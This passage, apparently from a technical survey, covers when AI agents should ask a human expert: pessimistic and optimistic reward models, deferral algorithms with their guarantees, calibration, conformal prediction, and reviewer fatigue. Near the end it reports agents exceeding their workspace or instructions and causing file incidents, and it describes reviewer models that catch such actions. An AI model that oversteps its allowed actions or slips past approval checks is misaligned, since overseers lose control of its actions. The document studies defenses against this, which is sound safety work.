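Without a KL penalty, training failed badly against the ordinary reward model but not against the pessimistic one. The best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points better than the standard approach of using the ordinary model with a KL penalty. The advantage was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where PET scored 98.3 and the ordinary model with the penalty scored 91.8.

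How far the policy moved from its starting point is more informative for deferral. The policy trained against the pessimistic reward without a penalty reached a KL divergence of 114, compared with 9.2 for the standard method, and its summaries were still as good. A pessimistic model that rejected everything unfamiliar could not have produced a policy so far from its starting point. It seems that, at least in this task, the loss limit can be loose enough to allow new answers while still catching overrated ones.

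Xu and colleagues optimize a policy against the pessimistic model without asking a human. An agent that defers would use that model to screen individual actions, and the experiment doesn't show how many harmful actions it would flag or how many harmless ones it would delay. Mei and colleagues also report improvements, from an optimistic reward model in a summarization task and a pessimistic one in a question-answering task, so their results also concern only one of the two models at a time.

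### Using both bounds to call in a human

*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to using a pair of pessimistic and optimistic models to trigger human review. Its algorithms learn by trial and error in episodes, such as the treatment of one patient. Before each episode, they output two certificates: an interval for the current policy's expected total reward, and an upper limit on how far the policy may fall short of the best possible one. If either certificate is unsatisfactory, a person can intervene, for example by choosing the treatment for that patient.

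The calculation takes little extra work because optimistic learning algorithms already maintain an upper bound on the value of the best policy, and the same statistics yield a lower bound on the value of the current one. The current policy can fall short of the best by at most the difference between these bounds. An algorithm could make its certificates trivially true by always reporting the widest possible range, so Dann and colleagues also require a bound either on the sum of the certificates over time or on how often they exceed any given level. They describe this as a generalization of KWIK, in which an algorithm only declares whether its output meets an accuracy level fixed in advance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using certificates as a "deployment gate", where an operator releases a policy only once its possible shortfall is below a tolerance and otherwise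 collects more data.

A certificate covers the expected total over a whole episode, whereas the three-way rule applies to a single action. A policy with an excellent certificate can therefore still include a step that a person would have stopped. The proofs also assume a small, finite set of situations and actions, or a family of such problems whose properties depend linearly on known background information, such as a patient's history. Neither assumption holds for an agent that works on a company's servers.

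No known trial has tested the complete three-way rule on single actions. There is separate evidence for each of the parts it combines, which are the pessimistic reward models of RLHF, the forced alternatives of selective classification and the certificates of reinforcement learning. It is still unknown how often an agent using both the pessimistic and the optimistic model would interrupt its expert, or how many of those interruptions would be false alarms.

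## Agents that ask an expert when their models differ: algorithms and guarantees

An agent that cannot ask for help has no safe way to learn in an unknown environment where some mistakes are permanent. Kosoy (2019) illustrates this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that has two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step. The other moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, it can only find out by trying one, and whichever it tries first could lead to the trap.

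Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake or that the task restarts at intervals. An agent that can ask an expert for the safe action doesn't need those assumptions. A proof about such an agent is useful only if it shows both that the agent does about as well as the expert and that its questions become rare, because an agent that always asks meets the first condition trivially.

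### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that judges its options using a set of plausible world-models, which are programs that predict the observation and reward that will follow each action. The agent starts with a prior weight for every world-model on a possibly infinite list. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability its model assigned to what happened, then rescaling so that they sum to 1.

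To choose a policy, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a fraction β of the total. These models are the plausible set M. The agent adopts the policy with the best worst case:

chosen policy = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M of V_ν(π) ]

V_ν(π) is the expected reward from following policy π if world-model ν is correct, with later rewards counting for less and the result scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Invented values for two policies in the database snapshot example show how β matters. One policy begins by deleting the snapshot and the other by archiving it.

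| World-model | Weight | Value of deleting | Value of archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy exists | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A second copy exists but is out of date | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| This is the last copy | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.95, the agent needs to consider only the top two models, which together hold 0.97 of the weight. Deleting the snapshot has a worst case of 0.7 and archiving it has a worst case of 0.6, so the agent deletes it. With β = 0.98, the agent must also consider the third model. The worst case of deleting then drops to 0, so the agent archives the snapshot.

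Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent would learn little on its own. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it defer at any step, under the following rule.

1. The agent draws one world-model at random according to the weights. It also draws one model of the expert's policy, from a separate list whose weights it updates whenever the expert acts.
2. It computes X, the value that the expert's policy would have if both draws were correct.
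3. It computes Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a positive random number Z and asks the expert if X > Y + Z. It also asks whenever Y = 0, which means that every policy could turn out to be worth nothing.

A more pessimistic agent, meaning one with a higher β, asks the expert more often. Suppose that X is 0.75 and that Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. With β = 0.98, Y is 0.5, so the agent asks the expert when Z is below 0.25, which has a probability of 1 in 8. With β = 0.95, Y is 0.7 and the probability of asking falls to 1 in 40.

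X comes from a single random draw and usually reflects what the agent already believes, so it isn't an optimistic value like the one in the three-way rule. If the expert would do much better only under a world-model with a weight of 0.03, the agent draws that model at about three steps in a hundred and has no reason to ask at the rest. X also measures the expert's whole future policy instead of the action under review, and it can be lower than Y. Cohen and Hutter adapted the method from Thompson sampling, a 1933 technique for choosing actions using random draws from current beliefs. The method works over a long run because the agent keeps drawing every model that keeps some weight, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent asks before a particular risky step.

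### Respect for precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least approaches the value of the expert's:

lim inf [ V(agent's policy) − V(expert's policy) ] ≥ 0

They also prove that the probability of asking tends to 0. Both results depend on the fact that a model can keep its weight only by predicting about as well as the true one. The models in the plausible set therefore come to agree about the results of whatever the agent does, though they may disagree forever about actions that nobody takes. If the expert's policy were worth clearly more, X would keep exceeding Y, and the agent would keep asking until it had seen enough of the expert's results to correct its low estimate.

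The safety result uses that lasting disagreement. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the deletion of the last copy of a record. Now take a world-model that matches the true one exactly, except that after E the reward is 0 for ever. As long as E has not happened, this doom model has predicted every observation as well as the truth, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough to keep the doom model in the plausible set, any policy that would cause E at the next step has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses a different policy or, if none has a positive worst case, asks the expert. Writing w_E for the doom model's prior weight, Cohen and Hutter's bound becomes

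P(the agent itself never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w_E

The bound holds for every event E that is simple enough for the listed models to detect, including failures that no designer has thought of. However, the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w_E is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, so the agent has to plan for the worst case across all but a hundred-millionth of its belief.

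The argument applies to harmless events as well as harmful ones. An agent this cautious would also avoid using a new compression tool until the expert had used it. The protection against an event also ends once there is a precedent for it. If the expert deletes the last copy of a worthless record, the bound for "deleting a last copy" no longer applies. Narrower events, such as deleting the last copy of a customer's record, remain covered, but they need longer descriptions and will usually have smaller prior weights.

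The agent can still outperform its expert. Cohen and Hutter describe an expert who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever β is. An outside observer could therefore tell the agent's choices from the expert's, even though the agent never does anything the expert has not done.

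The results about value and questions hold only in the limit and include no rate of convergence, so the agent may do worse than the expert over any finite period. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps rule out the usual kind of performance bound in environments as general as theirs.

### The conservative imitator

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) obtained finite bounds by giving the agent the simpler job of acting as the expert would. The agent needs no world-model or reward, only a list of possible models of the expert, each giving a probability for every action. Earlier proofs about imitation covered tasks that restart, such as driving with a new car after each crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted a proof for a single continuous run, like the work of a sales representative who cannot restart a relationship with a client.

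The agent updates the models' weights from the expert's choices alone. A model is in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, so a smaller α gives a larger set. For each action a, the agent finds the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and takes the action by itself with exactly that probability:

P(agent takes a by itself) = min over π in the plausible set of π(a)

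These minima usually add up to less than 1. The agent asks the expert with the probability left over:

θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a)

Suppose an agent must choose between deleting a snapshot and archiving it. One plausible model of the expert gives these actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The agent takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities the models give it, so it deletes with probability 0.4 and archives with probability 0.3. It asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.3.

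| Plausible models (delete, archive) | Minima | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6 |

In this design the disagreement score is the probability of asking, so it needs no threshold. Randomness that all the models predict equally doesn't raise the score, as the second row shows. If they all predict that the expert will flip a coin, the agent can flip one itself instead of asking. If each model is certain which action the expert will take, the rule becomes the same as that of the simplest KWIK algorithm. Adding a model to the plausible set can raise θ but never lower it.

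The minimum also ensures that, if the true model of the expert is in the plausible set, the agent by itself takes no action with a higher probability than the expert would, and so never takes one the expert would never take. The agent and expert together can still take an action more often than the expert alone, because the expert sometimes chooses it when asked. If (0.7, 0.3) is the truth, the overall probability of archiving is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39. In general, the overall probability of an action is at most (1 + θ) times the expert's own probability of taking it.

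### A trial with restaurant recommendations

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency. The expert recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing yes or no for each of four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The imitator has twelve such probabilities to learn, so its list contains 3¹² = 531,441 models of the expert. A client leaves once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the correct set. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves after one restaurant without one.

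The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the agent for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. No client ever left, and the agent asked 486.75 ± 52.63 questions per run, which is 1.5 per cent of the steps. On average, only three steps in eight involved a client. At the rest, every model predicted that the expert would do nothing, so the agent did not ask. Each run had roughly 12,300 client requests, and the agent asked the expert about approximately 4 per cent of them.

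The agent asked roughly 162 questions per client, which is close to what the set-up would suggest. With an α of 10⁻¹⁴, a model stays in the plausible set until the better models are about 10¹⁴ times as likely. If the true probability of a yes is ⅓, ruling out ⅔ to that standard takes about 140 of the expert's answers on average. After 1,000 steps of one run, the probabilities that the plausible models assigned to a particular recommendation for the second client still ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the agent used 0.11.

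Unsurprisingly, the clients stayed, since they would leave at odds of 100 to 1 while the agent waited for odds of 10¹⁴ to 1. The trial didn't include a less cautious imitator, which might have lost some of them. The true model was on the list by design, and requests arrived at random regardless of the agent's earlier recommendations. The trial therefore shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but doesn't test how well it handles situations created by its own actions.

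### Bounds on questions and on unlikely events

Cohen and colleagues' guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the true model of the expert. The true model stays in the plausible set for the whole run with probability at least

1 − α / w

If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, this is 99 per cent. A smaller α makes the agent safer but weakens the bound on questions. With |A| possible actions, the expected sum of the cubed asking probabilities over an endless run satisfies

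E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards 0, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ fell as 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

The size of the bound is a more serious weakness. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹. In the restaurant trial it exceeds 10⁴⁴ for any value of w, although the sum of cubes it limits cannot exceed the number of steps, 32,768. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the agent asked so few questions. The bound is also very sensitive to w. If α stays at one hundredth of w, dividing the true model's prior weight by ten makes the bound about 10,000 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better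 rate is possible.

Their last theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the expert acted alone. Let p be the probability that some bad event would happen within t steps under the expert, and let c = t² · |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³. The probability that it happens under the agent, while the true model stays in the plausible set, is at most

c / [ ln(c/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (c/p)^(1/3)/3) ]³

The bound approaches 0 as p does, but extremely slowly. With the same w and α, two actions and 1,000 steps, it drops below 1 only when p is smaller than about e^(−360,000,000). No realistic accident is that improbable, so for events that are merely rare, the theorem shows that the bound falls with p but doesn't give a usable figure. The theorem is much more useful for things the expert would never do. In that case p = 0 and the bound is 0, which also follows directly from taking the minimum. If the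 expert would never delete a snapshot tagged "legal", the agent won't delete one by itself as long as the true model remains plausible.

This theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness: an action has the same effects whoever takes it. A client who replies differently to the same message depending on whether a program or a person sent it would violate that condition.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

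The agent Kosoy proposed has a finite number N of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the expert behaves in it.

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and adopts the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the surviving hypotheses. If any of them gives the expert no chance of taking that action in the present state, the agent delegates the choice to the expert.
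3. After each step, it updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a limit η.

The check relies on Kosoy's assumption that the expert never takes an action that leads into a trap. If every surviving hypothesis gives the expert some chance of taking an action, and one of those hypotheses is true, the action is safe. If even one surviving hypothesis gives the expert no chance of taking it, the agent asks the expert. The agent discards a hypothesis once its probability drops below η, which lets it take calculated risks. The chance that it discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1).

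The questions eventually become rare because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ about what the expert might do, so the expert's choice helps to tell them apart. The agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and each delegation provides at least on the order of ηε units of information, where ε is a lower bound on the probability that the expert takes an optimal action. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most on the order of ln N / (ηε).

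Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy gives rates at which the agent's losses and delegations grow with its planning horizon H, roughly the number of future steps it cares about. For suitable settings, the total reward lost compared with the best possible policy grows as H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times as long thus increases the number of delegations only tenfold and cuts the bound on the average loss per step to a tenth. The agent can also do much better than its expert, who may act almost at random as long as every action is safe and the optimal one has a probability above ε.

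These rates come with large constants. The bound on lost reward contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. Even ignoring the other factors, the bound is then uninformative for horizons shorter than about a trillion steps. The proof also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, so it doesn't apply to a server, which is never in exactly the same condition twice.

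### Asking about unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. Its agent decides when to ask by measuring how far a situation is from those it has already asked about, rather than by comparing models. Each step has some probability of avoiding irreparable harm. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding such harm for the whole run, and the agent aims to come close to the expert's product. It never observes the probabilities, since in reality people only see whether a disaster happened.

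Plaut and colleagues first prove that the task is impossible without further assumptions. They divide the range of situations into many sections, each with a different correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. An agent that rarely asks for help must therefore guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long enough run the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, which the expert would certainly avoid.

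To rule out such cases, they assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that similar situations call for similar actions. In symbols, let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a is safe in situation x, and let π be the expert's policy. For some constant L and any two situations x and x′,

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

Copying the expert's answer from a nearby situation can then do only limited damage. The agent asks the expert at random times and uses the answers to learn a policy that predicts the expert's choices. Before taking an action the policy recommends, the agent finds the closest earlier situation in which the expert chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the expert instead.

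This agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, even when predictions agree. It would still ask before deleting a tagged snapshot if five models all approved the deletion, but its measure of distance has to take the tag into account, as do the categories behind a confidence bound. Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar situations is easier than constructing a full description in which distances behave well, but they concede that detection is far from trivial.

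*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in an environment where its own actions determine what it meets next. The paper proves that, without any restarts, the total reward lost compared with the expert and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The proof relies on the agent never seeing the payoffs, which means its behaviour has to be safe under every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, including functions built from the probabilities of reaching particular states. Staying close to the expert under all these functions keeps both the states the agent later reaches and its reward close to the expert's.

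The 2025 paper also changes the rates for avoiding catastrophe. Its bound on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The 2024 bound grew as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). In exchange, the bound on added risk falls slightly more slowly, as T^(−1/(2n+2)) instead of T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With one dimension and a million steps, the new rate gives about 32,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. With ten dimensions it gives about 534,000, or more than half of all steps. The run would have to last 10⁴⁴ steps to bring that share down to 1 per cent.

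| Agent | When it asks | Assumption about the expert | Bound on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | A sampled value of the expert's policy exceeds the agent's worst case plus noise, or the worst case is 0 | The expert's policy is on the agent's list | Probability per step tends to 0, with no rate |
| Conservative imitator | With a probability equal to its models' disagreement | The expert's policy is on the agent's list | Expected sum of cubed probabilities is finite |
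| Delegative agent | Some surviving hypothesis gives the expert no chance of taking the action | The expert avoids all traps and is sometimes optimal | Grows as H^(1/4) |
| Distance-based agent (2025) | No similar earlier case has the same answer | The expert's policy is learnable, and similar cases call for similar actions | Grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

### What the proofs take for granted

All four agents need some form of realizability. The two that Cohen and Hutter worked on need the truth to be on a list and to have positive prior weight, Kosoy's agent needs it to be one of N hypotheses, and the distance-based agent needs the expert's policy to be in a known class. Without realizability, all the models can make the same mistake, as in KWIK learning, and more data won't necessarily help. Bayes' rule moves weight towards whichever listed models predict best, so the agent can become more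 confident in a wrong answer as it asks fewer questions. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many contexts. They think it plausible that a close approximation of the expert would be enough, but haven't proved it.

In theory, a designer can make realizability a very weak assumption by listing every world-model that a computer could run. But no computer can update the weights of such a list, and Cohen and Hutter call their agent intractable except for very simple model classes. A shorter list makes the calculation possible but is more likely to omit the true model. In the restaurant trial, the half-million models were manageable because the twelve features were independent, which let a program represent all the weights with 36 numbers. An ensemble of five neural networks has neither a list nor meaningful prior weights. A designer can compute θ from five trained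 policies, but no theorem then bounds the chance that the expert's real policy is missing from the set.

Even if the true model is among the candidates, someone has to choose α without knowing w. If α is larger than w, the true model is no longer guaranteed to stay in the plausible set. If α is far smaller, the agent may keep asking the expert for a very long time. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating w, but they suggest letting the expert act alone for a while at the start. If models holding half of the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true model's weight nearly doubles each time, and twenty such steps would raise it from one in a million to a large share. But models that differ from the true one only in rare cases, such as tagged snapshots, lose no weight until such a case arises.

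The proofs also rely on an expert who is safe to copy. The imitator learns the expert's mistakes too, and the pessimistic agent's safety theorem explicitly allows for the expert causing the disaster. Kosoy assumes that the expert never enters a trap, which is a hard standard for a person supervising an unfamiliar system late at night.

In all of these designs the expert chooses the action, whereas many practical systems ask a person to approve the agent's proposal. Cohen and Hutter note that this difference matters because people who would never stumble into a dangerous sequence of actions themselves may still fail to recognize one when they see it. For example, a storage operator might never think of moving a snapshot to a disk that another program wipes every Sunday, but might approve the move if the agent proposed it.

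## Turning a disagreement score into a decision to ask

To weigh a possible error against the burden of asking a human, a designer needs the probability that an action is a mistake. The snapshot deletion's standard deviation of 1.12 doesn't give that probability, because if every ensemble member doubled its estimates, the score would double while the risk stayed the same. The designer has to work out the probability from past cases with known outcomes, a step statisticians call calibration.

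### From a score to a probability of error

The simplest method groups past proposals by score and counts the mistakes in each group. An invented record of 4,000 storage actions might look like this.

| Standard deviation | Past actions | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Above 0.5 | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The snapshot falls in the last group, so its estimated probability of error is 15 per cent. In the first group, six actions were wrong even though the ensemble members hardly disagreed. Calibration accounts for such errors, but only for the kinds in the record.

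The cases have to come from outside the training data, because ensemble members tend to agree about cases they trained on. The designer also needs enough cases, because even a group with no mistakes must contain about 200 before the designer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1.5 per cent.

A small network can replace the groups. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE* (2026), trained one for ensembles of three or five models that diagnose medical scans. Its inputs are the highest probability in the ensemble's averaged prediction and the entropy of that prediction. It learns from held-out scans with known diagnoses to estimate the probability that the ensemble is wrong. Over twelve datasets, it reduced the error among accepted scans, averaged across all possible rejection rates, by 68.2 per cent compared with a standard confidence threshold.

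Some of these gains are based on very few cases. On one set of head scans, the measure fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with a five-member ensemble. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 scans. On that set, the standard threshold would have rejected five scans and the new method two, and both would have let two wrong diagnoses through. The second input, which Nguyen Hong and colleagues call disagreement, also rises when all members give the same uncertain prediction. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it can be calculated from the first input, so it adds no information. The results are better evidence for learning a threshold from known errors than for using disagreement.

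### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the agent is wrong, h the probability that the human is wrong, L the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected loss of pL. Asking has an expected loss of hL + c. The agent should therefore ask when

pL > hL + c, or p > h + c/L

If an error costs $1,000, the human errs 1 per cent of the time and a question costs $5, the agent should ask when its probability of error exceeds 0.01 + 5/1,000, or 1.5 per cent. In the invented record, this means asking whenever the standard deviation is above 0.1, so the earlier threshold of 0.5 would be too high.

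At the same prices, the threshold varies widely with the stakes. For a $10 mistake in a file name, the agent should ask only when its probability of error exceeds 51 per cent. For a $100,000 mistake, the threshold is 1.005 per cent. It never falls below 1 per cent, however large the loss, because the human errs 1 per cent of the time and cannot improve on an agent that errs less often.

The rule needs the human's error rate on the cases the agent would actually refer, which may be harder than average. In terms of who errs on the same case, it becomes:

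P(agent wrong, human right) − P(agent right, human wrong) > c/L

If agent and human make the same mistakes, both probabilities are small and asking achieves little, even when the agent is often wrong.

### Question budgets and target error rates

A team may have time to answer only a fixed number of questions. If it can answer 200 for every 10,000 actions, the designer sets the threshold so that 2 per cent of past scores exceed it. The designer doesn't need to estimate any losses, but the agent will ask about trivial matters in a quiet week. If it enforces the limit strictly, it will also fail to ask about serious ones in a bad week.

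Using the whole budget can also make decisions worse. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues simulated systems that referred the least certain cases to a doctor. They used ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, which 66 doctors had assessed. Joint accuracy rose with the first referrals and fell once the doctors received too many cases that the model would have judged better. The best referral rate was 40 per cent for one method and 5 per cent for another.

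Konuk and colleagues compared a deep ensemble with six other kinds of model and found that none was clearly best. The ensemble did slightly better at hospitals outside the training data. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed tumours and false alarms, was 0.760 without any doctor involved, against 0.723 for a single ordinary network. But the ensemble was no better at identifying its own errors, scoring 0.752 against the single network's 0.760 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its advantage therefore seems to come from better diagnoses rather than a better signal for when to ask.

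A designer can instead set a target for the error rate among actions taken without asking. When errors are rare, a target that sounds strict can be easy to meet. If 1 per cent of all actions are wrong, an agent that never asks already meets a target of 99 per cent accuracy. In other cases, the agent may be unable to meet the target without asking too many questions. Nguyen Hong and colleagues choose the threshold that best balances a target accuracy, a target rejection rate and a penalty for poor calibration. They aimed for 99 per cent accuracy while rejecting 5 per cent of scans, but on the head scans they reached 92.9 per cent accuracy and rejected 6.7 per cent.

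### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single best answer with a set of answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, of containing the correct one. The agent acts if the set contains one answer and asks a human if it contains several.

1. For each case, the program computes 1 minus the probability that the ensemble's averaged prediction gave to the correct answer.
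2. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 95th smallest as its limit. Suppose this is 0.70.
3. For a new case, it puts every answer with a probability of at least 0.30 into the set.

If the ensemble assigns a probability of 0.55 to archiving the snapshot, 0.40 to deleting it and 0.05 to keeping it, the set contains archiving and deleting, so the agent asks a human. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the agent archives the snapshot without asking.

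The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the ensemble is badly calibrated, but the sets become larger.

However, the 95 per cent is an average over all cases, including those that go to a human. Suppose the set has one answer in 80 per cent of cases. If all the failures occur in these cases, the agent is wrong in 5/80, or 6.25 per cent, of its unsupervised actions, four times the limit from the cost rule. Snapshots with a legal tag might make up 1 per cent of cases, and the program could get every one of them wrong without violating the guarantee.

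Exchangeability is hard to maintain for an agent. It fails when a company moves its data to new servers, when an attacker starts writing the files the agent reads, or when the agent's own actions change the cases it sees next. It also fails if the calibration cases are only the ones the agent asked about, because those are unusually doubtful. Konuk and colleagues found that the best rate of referring cases to humans was higher at unfamiliar hospitals and with unfamiliar devices, so a threshold chosen in one setting may not work in another.

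Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, also use the set to choose which person to ask. They pick the expert who was most accurate on cases where both the expert's answer and the true answer belong to the set. If the set contains "delete the snapshot" and "keep it as evidence", a company lawyer may be the best choice despite knowing little about storage.

### Rules that learn when the human is better

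In learning to defer, a system uses records of what the model and the human each got right to learn when to ask. It might learn that its operator is good at spotting last copies but poor at judging compression formats, and send the operator only the first kind of case. A threshold on the agent's uncertainty alone can't make this distinction.

Learned rules need a lot of data, and they have to be retrained when the team of experts changes. In experiments by Bary and colleagues, learned rules used 8,000 labels from each expert for images of skin lesions and 50,000 for everyday photographs, while the conformal method they proposed used 840 and 1,500. When data were scarce, the conformal method was more accurate than the learned rules with only 8.7 per cent as many expert labels. However, the skin-lesion experts were synthetic, and the method used single models instead of ensembles.

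Distribution shift affects learned rules too. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) respond by using epistemic uncertainty to switch between deferral policies. They report that this outperformed earlier methods in fraud detection, where error costs are unequal and reviewer time is limited.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, let the rule adapt while the agent works. They prove that the best rule is to ask when the probability that help would improve the output exceeds a threshold. The agent doesn't know this probability, so it estimates it with a score. It always asks when the score is above the current threshold, and asks at random with a small probability μ when the score is below. The random questions are necessary because an agent that acts alone never learns whether help would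 have changed the result. The threshold is lowered when help proves useful on a case below it, and raised slightly when help proves useful on a case above it.

This method controls the share of cases in which help would have been useful but the agent did not ask. Its guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it becomes informative only after a great many cases. With μ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.015, values from one of the paper's tests, the 95 per cent bound allows the share to exceed its target by 74 percentage points after 1,000 cases where help would have been useful, and by 6 points after 100,000.

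Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, with three language models. They compared it with letting each model decide when to ask, and set the method's target miss rate to the share of useful help that the model missed on its own. Scores learned from a numerical representation of the prompt led to fewer requests in all 12 combinations of task and model. The models' own stated confidence was unreliable as a score. None of the agents used an ensemble, and the help came from the datasets or a stronger model instead of a person. Matching the models' own miss rate is also a modest standard, since one model missed 34 per cent of useful help on household planning.

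### What the questions cost the reviewer

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are wrong. Its signal catches 80 per cent of the errors and flags 5 per cent of the correct actions. The agent then asks 80 + 495 = 575 questions, of which only 80, about one in seven, concern real errors. Another 20 errors raise no question. At the prices used above, the totals are:

| Policy | Questions | Expected errors | Total cost |
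|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Ask when the signal flags an action | 575 | 25.75 | $28,625 |
| Ask about every action | 10,000 | 100 | $150,000 |

These figures assume that the reviewer errs 1 per cent of the time on any kind of question. Reviewers did much worse in a test of permission prompts. The AI company Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its programming agent, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time. If the storage reviewer caught errors at that rate, 69 of the 80 flagged errors would get through. With the 20 errors that were never flagged, the total cost would be about $92,000, nearly as much as never asking.

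The refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention caused by repeated requests. But the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only a small part of the problem. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, may explain more. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real operator. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaces most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

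Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer would approve 99 per cent of prompts if 99 per cent were harmless, but the contrast with plans is more telling. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of preference. A designer who calibrates an ensemble on past approvals would therefore count some mistakes as correct actions.

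Many people respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and similarly concluded that their reliance on user approval creates a high risk of fatigue.

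Companies have begun using a second model to review an agent's actions before involving a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In an illustrative 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the agent's restricted workspace and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and rejected seven, only three of which led to a question. In a separate test on synthetic cases where the agent exceeded its instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3 per cent.

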